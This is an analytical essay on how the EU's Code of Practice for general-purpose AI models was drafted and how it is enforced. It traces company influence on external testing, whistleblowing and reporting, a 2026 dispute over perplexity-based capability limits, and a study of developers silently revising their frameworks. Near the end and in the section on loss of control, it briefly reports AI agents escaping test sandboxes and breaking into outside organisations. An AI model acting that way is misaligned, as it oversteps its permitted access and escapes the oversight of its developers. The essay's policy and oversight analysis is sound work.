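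The chairs responded in December with a compromise that favoured the companies. A developer needed outside assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. Similarity to a model already on the market counted as sufficient evidence of no added risk. If the developer looked for assessors in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

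Companies still objected, and in lobbying papers on the second draft they asked the chairs to encourage external assessment without requiring it. They argued that giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering support and computing power went far beyond what developers then did. They proposed alternatives for the period after release, such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

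On the other side, the *Position Statement* (2025) from interface, a Berlin think tank, argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital for the integrity of companies' safety processes. The statement, published on 20 March after the third draft had already moved towards that position, described mandatory assessment as still "fiercely contested".

In the third draft the chairs reversed the starting point. Developers would need independent assessors for every systemic risk they had identified unless the model qualified for an exemption. The main exemption was for a model at least as safe as another model already on the market. The chairs now set conditions for this comparison:

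- The earlier model had to have passed through the code's risk process, or have been on the market before 2 May 2025, and have no known serious safety flaws.
- The developer needed enough insight into the earlier model's design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The draft assumed this only for the developer's own models and fully open-source ones.
- The new model could not score higher on relevant tests, have additional capabilities or create new ways for harm to occur.

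The third draft's condition about insight closed a large gap in the second. A developer might have a new model that is more capable in biology than its predecessor, but no more capable than a rival's closed model already on sale. Under the second draft, the developer could have argued that its model added nothing to the risk already on the market. Under the third, it usually could not use the rival's model for comparison, because competitors rarely show each other how their closed models and safeguards work.

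The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft". It cited the narrower range of risks and the apparent loss of whistleblower protections. But it welcomed a change that would make it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from external assessment. Both judgements fit the text, though some other rules became stricter. The chairs set fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents and extended how long companies must keep the records from 12 months to 36.

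The third draft also contained concessions on external evaluation. Developers would have until November 2025 to find assessors, could choose among those that qualified, and could turn down any that refused to protect confidential information. The second draft had also required outside assessment when a company lacked expertise of its own, and the chairs dropped that rule. A developer that knew little about biological weapons would no longer need an outside assessor for that reason alone if its model met the conditions for being similarly safe.

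The final rule, in an appendix to the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, still requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

1. **The model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk.** The developer must compare it with a reference model that has passed the code's full risk process or was on the market before the chapter appeared. It needs sufficient insight into that model, must not foresee any materially different route to harm, and must find no meaningful increase in relevant test scores.
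2. **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, and keep information secure. Those who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to protect them.

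The first exemption applies risk by risk. The developer in the earlier example could skip outside testing for cyberattacks if its new model were no better at hacking than the old one, but it would still need outside testing for biological weapons. The exemption therefore helps most with minor updates and smaller versions of existing models. One weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it.

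The second exemption is easier to abuse, because a developer that offers evaluators too little time or money may find that nobody suitable applies. The requirement to search early makes this harder, as does the final text's public call, which is longer than the two weeks suggested in the third draft. But the developer is still the first to judge how much to allow for uncertainty.

Changes to the rules on testing after release were more mixed. In the third draft, the chairs dropped "non-restrictive" access after objections and said that access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, was enough. But they also asked for selected researchers to have access to versions without certain safeguards, which would reveal more. They cut how long a developer could normally delay publication of the findings from the 60 days suggested in the second draft to 30. The final text allows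 30 business days and exempts similarly safe models. It also provides for free access for researchers and protection from legal retaliation if they follow the rules.

Overall, the final duty to use external evaluators is stronger than the second draft's and clearer than the first's. Companies had asked the chairs in papers to make the duty voluntary, but most of the main frontier developers still signed the code.

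### Do the companies' objections to outside testing hold up?

The shortage of evaluators was probably the companies' best practical argument. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires secure facilities and expertise in both biology and AI, which few organisations have. The chairs had acknowledged the industry's "current immaturity" in the first draft, before companies commented on it. The shortage justifies an exemption when no evaluator is available, which all the later versions included, but it does not justify making the duty voluntary, because evaluators are unlikely to invest in staff and equipment if developers can decline to use them.

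Security is also a serious concern, because an outside evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could misuse it or let someone steal it. This is a good reason to vet evaluators and limit what each one can see. The third draft already told developers to give the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous tests, and to add protection when evaluators needed more access. Given those conditions, security is a weak reason for a general exemption from outside testing.

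The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because companies in many industries show confidential material to auditors and consultants under contract. Once the chairs made confidentiality a condition of the work, a developer could exclude any evaluator that refused to accept that condition.

The legal objection is stronger. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators, and Recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing. A developer could reasonably say that the code went further than the Act. However, the code is voluntary, and the Act also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chairs could argue that a company's own tests are not reliable enough for the most serious of these risks, especially when the company wants to release the model.

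The text gave little basis for the fear that developers would need prior approval to release a model. No version let an assessor block a release, and in the second draft the chairs wrote that developers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and need not follow them.

### Whistleblower protection shrank to an example

Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a risk. The first draft would have committed signatories to set up reporting channels, protect those who used them, and tell staff about any AI Office mailbox for complaints.

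The chairs added detail in the second draft because various participants had asked them to restate the main duties from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. Companies with more than 50 employees would have had to provide confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. They would also have had to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion and harassment. The chairs encouraged smaller companies to do much the same.

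In March the chairs replaced all this with a short promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind staff of the mailbox every year. They moved the reference to the directive into text intended for a recital. They explained that some stakeholders feared legal confusion if the code's summary differed from the directive, while several small firms and civil society organisations wanted to keep a reference to it. The chairs did not say which stakeholders had raised the concern, so the change cannot be attributed to frontier developers.

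The worry about confusion was not very well founded, since the second draft stated that its list was incomplete and did not affect the directive. But removing the list did limited harm to workers, because companies must follow the directive whether or not the code repeats it.

The third draft was broader in one respect. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive protects people who report infringements of the Act. The third draft's promise covered any information about systemic risks, including a worker's knowledge of a dangerous capability that breaks no rule or whose legal status is unclear, and it applied to companies of every size.

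The final text kept whistleblower protection but made it much weaker. Samwald and colleagues placed it in a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture, among examples of what such a culture looks like. These include informing workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Other examples are leaders who set the right tone and internal channels that staff use.

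The third draft had a separate commitment that a single act of retaliation against an employee would have broken. The final text instead gives non-retaliation as an example of the healthy risk culture that signatories must promote. This is dilution, because a company accused of punishing an employee could point to its surveys, its incentives and its well-used reporting channels to argue that its culture was healthy overall. The AI Office could still treat retaliation as strong evidence that the culture was unhealthy. The change came after the last public draft, so no published note explains it.

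### Public reporting: the clearest sign of company influence

In the first draft, signatories promised to publish their frameworks and model reports so that outsiders could better understand and reduce systemic risks. They could redact anything whose publication would substantially increase those risks, and commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good.

A month later the chairs let companies publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards and system cards that developers already release with new models. According to a note in the second draft, the chairs eased the requirements because providers had complained that publishing model reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the AI Act.

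The chairs slightly overstated their concession by presenting the redaction of commercial secrets as part of the change, although the first draft had contained the same rule in almost the same words. The real concession was the choice of document, because the code prescribed the contents of a model report, whereas a company decides what goes into a system card, however long and informative it may be.

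The third draft went further, requiring signatories to publish documents only where this was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The chairs said they wanted to align the code better with the Act. Poor alignment had been one of the providers' two complaints about the first draft. In the same note, the chairs acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

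That acknowledgement undermines the other complaint, about the burden. A duty to do what most developers already do adds little to their work, and matters mainly when one of them decides to stop. Protecting secrets and security was not a good reason either, since every draft allowed redactions for both. The legal argument was sounder, because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to publish their risk assessments. The chairs could have justified publication as a way of mitigating risk, since outside researchers may notice what a company missed, but that would have been a strained reading of the text.

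Under the final rule, a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. A signatory need not publish a report for a similarly safe model, and it need not publish its framework if all its models are similarly safe. The signatory initially decides whether publication is necessary, so the public cannot easily tell whether a signatory that has published nothing has broken the code.

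The final rule is plainly weaker than the one in the first draft, and companies very probably helped to weaken it. Providers objected on two grounds, the chairs acknowledged the objection when they first eased the rule, and the next draft eased it further on one of those grounds. The record of how companies influenced the text is less complete for each of the other three matters.

Companies also won a later deadline for sending model reports to the AI Office. Under the first draft, a developer had to send the report before deciding to release the model. Providers feared this implied they needed approval, so in December the chairs moved the deadline to the model's market release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. The chairs called this a clarification, but it allowed a developer to release a model before the regulator had read anything about its risks.

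In the same round, the chairs also dropped a requirement that the report sent to the AI Office be identical to the one the company used for its own decision. Some respondents had warned that the requirement would lead lawyers to insist on approving internal research into risks before staff could begin it. This is plausible, and a rule that discouraged staff from looking for risks would have defeated its own purpose. But without the requirement, the AI Office has a harder time finding out whether managers saw a less reassuring version of the report.

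## What technical expertise added and who supplied it

Officials usually justify inviting companies to help write safety rules by citing the companies' expertise. The argument assumes that developers know things about their models that others don't, that rules written without this knowledge would be unworkable or miss real risks, and that developers will share it candidly. The European Commission made a version of this argument when it told the Ombudsman that turning the AI Act's requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards.

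Companies' role as users of a standard is a weaker reason to include them in drafting it than their technical knowledge. A company that has to apply a standard can tell the drafters where the wording is unclear or a test is impossible to run. But it also saves money if the standard is lax, so someone with nothing to gain should check its claim that a clause is unworkable.

### Practices that developers had already published

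Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies for their most capable models before drafting of the code began in autumn 2024. In such a policy, a company names dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire, describes how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code requires a similar framework. The company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and keep its models below that level.

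*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) looks for such precedents in the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It searches them for passages relevant to each measure in the safety section of the code's third draft, and for most measures it finds passages from at least five companies. It does not judge whether any company complied, and a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure requires.

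A precedent also does not prove that the chairs took a measure from a company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared measures from the final code with developers' own policies. Under one of these measures, companies decide whether to develop or release a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. But the xAI policy it used dates from 20 August 2025 and the Google DeepMind policy from 22 September, both after the code came out. Where those versions match the code, the companies may have followed the chairs.

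Some company practices reached the code through people outside the companies. SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff also attended JTC 21's meetings, had published a framework that combined developers' practices with established risk management. In *The EU Code of Practice*, its founder, Campos (2025), said that the code had since "largely improved upon" this framework. Campos had a reason to stress the connection, but the claim is modest. Governments had also pushed companies to write safety policies in the first place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one.

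Developers supplied many of the ideas in the code, particularly testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds in advance. This is good evidence that they had useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that they needed privileged access to the chairs, because anyone could read their policies online.

### Did the code go beyond what companies already did?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". This seems to contradict Stelling and colleagues, but both can be right. If five companies each follow six out of ten measures, but not the same six, three companies could already be following each measure, while each company would still have to adopt four more. By combining the measures, the code can require more than any single company was doing, even if it contains hardly anything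 new.

The code's four mandatory risks closely follow company practice. OpenAI's first safety policy, from December 2023, tracked much the same risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not treat discrimination as a risk of this kind, and the chairs dropped it from the mandatory list. The chairs gave a legal reason, but they may also have found it easier to write detailed measures for risks that companies already knew how to test.

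In April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its policy. The chairs still kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, so the code did not simply track what companies were willing to do. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, so putting a practice into the code gives it some protection, even if the code only repeats what companies already do.

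The chairs asked for more external evaluation than developers said they were doing at the time, but less public reporting than was already common in the industry. Overall, the code mostly extended the better companies' practices to the rest of the industry.

### Risks that only some developers could study

Companies' knowledge also affects which risks the drafters take seriously. In March 2025, Hugging Face objected that smaller developers could not show they had adequately addressed three of the four mandatory risks, because there was no settled scientific way to measure them. It accepted that cyber offence was concrete enough to test, but complained that the text left developers to define "harmful" and "manipulation" and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. It also noted that the evidence the drafters cited for such concerns came mainly from commercial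 companies, which benefit when their models seem powerful.

Events have since undermined the dismissal of loss of control as a risk. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If the chairs had waited for a consensus among people without access to frontier models, they might have left out a risk that turned out to be real. But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the working groups, had also warned of it for years, so the warning did not come only from frontier developers.

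The complaint about the source of the evidence is stronger. When only the companies selling a product can study its risks, drafters have to trust them on how serious those risks are and how much it would cost to reduce them. Smaller developers may then have to follow procedures designed around the staff and computing power of large ones. Hugging Face also has commercial interests, since it hosts openly available models, but it made the constructive suggestion that developers share their evaluations. The code's second draft had encouraged larger companies to do this, and according to Hugging Face the third draft discouraged it.

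### Industry expertise and the February 2025 review

Industry supplies much of the expertise behind the AI standards. In January 2025, companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the JTC 21 participants Corporate Europe Observatory had identified. The following month, the Commission reviewed all the committee's draft standards for the AI Act.

About a dozen Commission officials took part, from the Joint Research Centre and three units of the digital department. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It covers, for example, whether a standard's requirements fit the law and whether others could reproduce its tests. The officials found faults in the technical requirements' level of detail, in how the standards worked together, and in the standards' structure and scope.

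The Commission has not published the comments, and it did not explain in its reply to the Ombudsman whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. Outsiders cannot tell without the drafts. Vagueness would fit the accounts of company experts who asked for guidance instead of metrics, while excessive or uneven detail would fit a committee in which academics wanted to close every loophole.

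The committee had many industry experts but did not produce drafts that the Commission could accept. The drafts were unfinished, and some of their faults had little to do with knowledge of AI, since making a dozen documents fit together takes editing and coordination. The experts also came from many kinds of company, few of which build frontier models. The review therefore shows that industry expertise was not enough, but not that the committee could have managed without it.

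The Commission concluded from the review that its own staff could assess AI standards. This is a self-assessment, but the officials did find faults that the committee then had to correct. According to the Commission, having officials in the meetings helps to catch such faults early. When it relied on outside consultants to check standards for other laws, it often found problems too late and had to reject the text or send it back.

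Some of the knowledge that the standards need comes from outside engineering. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because of the standard's concept of risk and its purpose, and engineers have no special authority on those questions. The civil society groups that the Commission describes as active in JTC 21 include 5Rights, which works on children's rights; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias. Equinet's members probably know more than most AI companies about whether a hiring tool treats people unlawfully.

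### What experts without access could not know

The AI Office appointed nine independent experts to lead the groups behind the code's safety chapter, according to the title page by Samwald and colleagues. They included Bengio, the former MEP Marietje Schaake, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. They could understand the research on evaluations, judge arguments about test design and notice when a company's request was self-serving.

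The chairs lacked companies' internal data. An academic without access to a company's models cannot know how its unreleased systems behave, how often its safeguards fail in testing, or how many of its engineers an outside evaluation would occupy. The chairs could ask, but they had no legal power to demand answers. Independent evaluators and government institutes see more, because developers let some of them test models before release. They usually test under agreements that the developer has to accept, and they may not be free to share what they learn.

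Outsiders can badly misjudge how much compute was used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This was far less than outsiders had estimated, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A regulator who trusted those estimates and raised the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would have excluded most of that year's Claude models.

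### A dispute over how to limit AI capability

The compute figures came out during an argument between OpenAI and Anthropic over a different measure, perplexity. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to their models' capability and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure on 30 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. The companies were doing what the drafters of a safety provision do when they choose the measurement that triggers a duty, although none of this is law.

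Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Developers also call this score pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

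Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal gives the figures:

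| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. A company facing such a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan thought it could do this by adjusting its training methods, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. It might, for example, leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later.

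The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cited evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

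### What the developers added to the argument

Outsiders had already made several of these objections. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies' scores are not comparable because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict an article equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. A model that splits the article into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, while one that splits it into 1,700 has a loss per token of 0.71 and would break a limit of 0.8. Using the same text for every model and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem.

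On 30 November, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raised both the token problem and the failure to count reinforcement learning. The same day, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much the second problem matters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

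Kaplan mainly provided evidence that Anthropic's own training environments had contributed to incidents, which outsiders could not have known. Outsiders could work out for themselves that the measure might miss reinforcement learning. Much of the developers' advantage seems to come from their access to data, which they could share without helping to draft the rule.

The exchange also shows why rivalry can be useful. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a crude limit would have bound Anthropic sooner. This gave Anthropic a reason to look for flaws in OpenAI's proposal, and it had the data to demonstrate them. By contrast, a group of developers submitted a joint paper during the drafting of the code. Companies have little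 reason to correct one another on matters where their interests coincide, such as the cost of outside checks.

### How candid the developers were

OpenAI published its perplexity scores more than a year after the chairs had finished the code, although the scores go back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan acknowledged that companies rarely share such data, and Anthropic released its own curve only after OpenAI's release and a public call on the blog for Anthropic to follow. Developers may have told the code's chairs more in private, but their workshops were confidential, so this cannot be checked.

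These disclosures were valuable and more than public relations, but each company chose when to publish and what to include. OpenAI measured its models on a small set of code from its own codebase, so nobody outside can repeat the measurement. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the scores of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI had measured it. Cotra and Denain have the skills to investigate, but they would need more data, and they described what would help.

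OpenAI's leaders did not propose anyone to check that companies kept to the limits, according to Constantin. Pachocki had wanted developers to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. According to Faisal, Kaplan went further and proposed placing third-party auditors inside the companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot access. Early in 2025, developers had asked the code's chairs in lobbying papers not to make outside assessment compulsory.

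## What the finished code obliges frontier developers to do

A frontier developer that signed the code has to follow three sets of rules. The AI Act sets legal duties for every provider of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The code adds detailed commitments on how to carry out those duties, which apply only to signatories. Each signatory must also write its own safety framework, which contains many of the decisive details, including how capable a model can become before the company has to hold it back. Companies have more direct control over these details than over the code, because they had to persuade the chairs to change any of its clauses.

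### Who decides when a model is too dangerous to release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including risks from a model's development. It does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

To find that level, the code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to divide each of the four mandatory risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around safeguards. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

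Each company chooses its own tiers. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into 100 simulated company networks. Its framework sets the dangerous tier at 40 break-ins with a margin of 10, so a score of 30 counts as reaching the tier. If the model scores 33, the company has to add safeguards before release, such as limiting access to vetted users. A rival that sets its tier at 60 with the same margin can release an equally capable model without those safeguards, although both companies have followed the same procedure. The AI Office could challenge the rival's reasoning, but the code contains no figure for the office to cite.

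| | AI Act | Code | Developer's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Defines systemic risk | Names four and requires a search for others | Which of the others are systemic |
| How much risk is too much | Sets no level | Requires measurable tiers and a safety margin | The tiers, the margin and the reasons for them |
| What happens above that level | The provider must mitigate the risk | No further development, release or use until the risk is acceptable | The safeguards for each tier |

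Lobbying may not be the reason the code lets companies set their own thresholds. Nobody has established a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous, and several developers had set their own thresholds before drafting began.

The code also limits this freedom. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the company must estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The company must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it internally. However, the glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. The code also accepts methods that go beyond best practice, but a company can more easily defend testing too little if the whole industry does the same.

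Gardhouse and colleagues warn that letting companies choose the thresholds could weaken the constraints on AI agents. They also find that the code requires extensive measures against malicious misuse, a risk that gets relatively little coverage in the Act. The code therefore gives regulators more to check than the Act alone, even with this discretion.

### What a signature changes

The European Commission told companies that "the Code does not impose obligations" beyond those in the Act, so a signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the law. Keeping every commitment does not guarantee compliance with the Act either, because the code's opening section states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

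Signatories mainly gain predictability, since the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. In the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and did not hold the delay against them.

A non-signatory such as Meta must instead rely on what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means". Meta doesn't have to use tiers when deciding whether to release a model, but it must persuade the Commission that its own method adequately assesses and reduces the risk.

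Incident reporting illustrates the difference. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory that reports a breach on the fourth day can be fairly confident that it was quick enough, while a non-signatory that reports on the tenth day can argue the same but risks the Commission disagreeing.

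Signatories commit only to the version they signed. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and, according to the European Commission, will invite signatories to sign any updated text. If a future version is stricter, developers can threaten not to sign it, as they did with the first.

### How signatories help interpret the code

The Signatory Taskforce gives companies a say in how the code works after publication. Most signatories have joined it, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce discussed safety and copyright at its fourth meeting. Among other things, the AI Office went through a measure on what signatories must tell rightsholders about their web crawlers.

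Regulators often talk to companies about how to apply a new rule, and a shared interpretation prevents one signatory from doing much less than another. But the taskforce's members are signatories, so NGOs and rightsholders do not have the same opportunity to argue for a stricter interpretation. Meta is also outside the taskforce. The interpretation matters because the code relies on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". If the AI Office accepted a narrow reading of one of them, the effect could be the same as weakening the clause. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

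### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that time it depended on companies' cooperation. Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests, The Next Web reported. Since 2 August 2026, four articles of the Act have given the Commission stronger tools:

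- *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information by a deadline.
- *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
- *Article 93* lets it request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.
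- *Article 101* lets it fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be only €6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. Breaking the code is not one of the grounds for a fine, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets one. Article 101 does not specify whether this should lower the fine for a company that made an effort or raise it for one that broke its commitments.

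Article 93 also makes it harder for the Commission to request safety measures than paperwork. The Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but the clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Before requesting that a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". This difference matters less because the Commission can fine a breach of Article 55 directly and can restrict or recall a model without such an evaluation.

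How well the Commission can use these powers depends partly on staff. Agence Europe reported that, before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on general-purpose models. These channels should help, since companies hold much of the information the office needs.

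The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

### When companies rewrite their own frameworks

A company can loosen its commitments by revising its safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes. The study collected 43 versions of frameworks from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of successive versions, tracing 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

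For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and the other four, all from xAI, did not.

| What the company's account disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
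| Only part of this, such as the general kind of commitment that had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Under the stricter reading, companies failed to properly disclose 64 per cent of the changes. Excluding new commitments, 230 of the 306 changes across all 12 pairs loosened the frameworks by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. Companies failed to properly disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that companies were hiding anything, because the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

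One Google DeepMind threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. Its next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change.

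The finding that companies disclosed nothing about 30 per cent of the changes is more reliable than the 64 per cent figure. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but they mostly agreed on whether it had mentioned the change at all. The 64 per cent figure also fell to 49 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

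The code would not prevent such changes. A signatory may rewrite its framework as long as the result is still state of the art and keeps risks acceptable. It must add a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed, but Zhu points out that a general remark about a whole class of commitments would satisfy this requirement. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy for most revisions of its framework, but it did not for the largest one.

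The code makes it harder to hide a change from the regulator. The AI Office receives each new version in full and can compare it with the last one to find changes the changelog omits. It could also ask whether a threshold without a number, such as Google DeepMind's, is still measurable. The public may not see even a summary, because signatories do not always have to publish one.

### What signatories must do before release

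Many of the code's commitments apply while a model is still in development. A signatory must run lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and must protect the model against theft throughout. It must approve its framework at least two weeks before release and complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market.

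After providers objected to reporting to the AI Office before release, the chairs moved the deadline to the release itself. The final text allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office may therefore receive the full test results three weeks after the public gets the model.

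Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how far the EU's rules apply to this period. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations.

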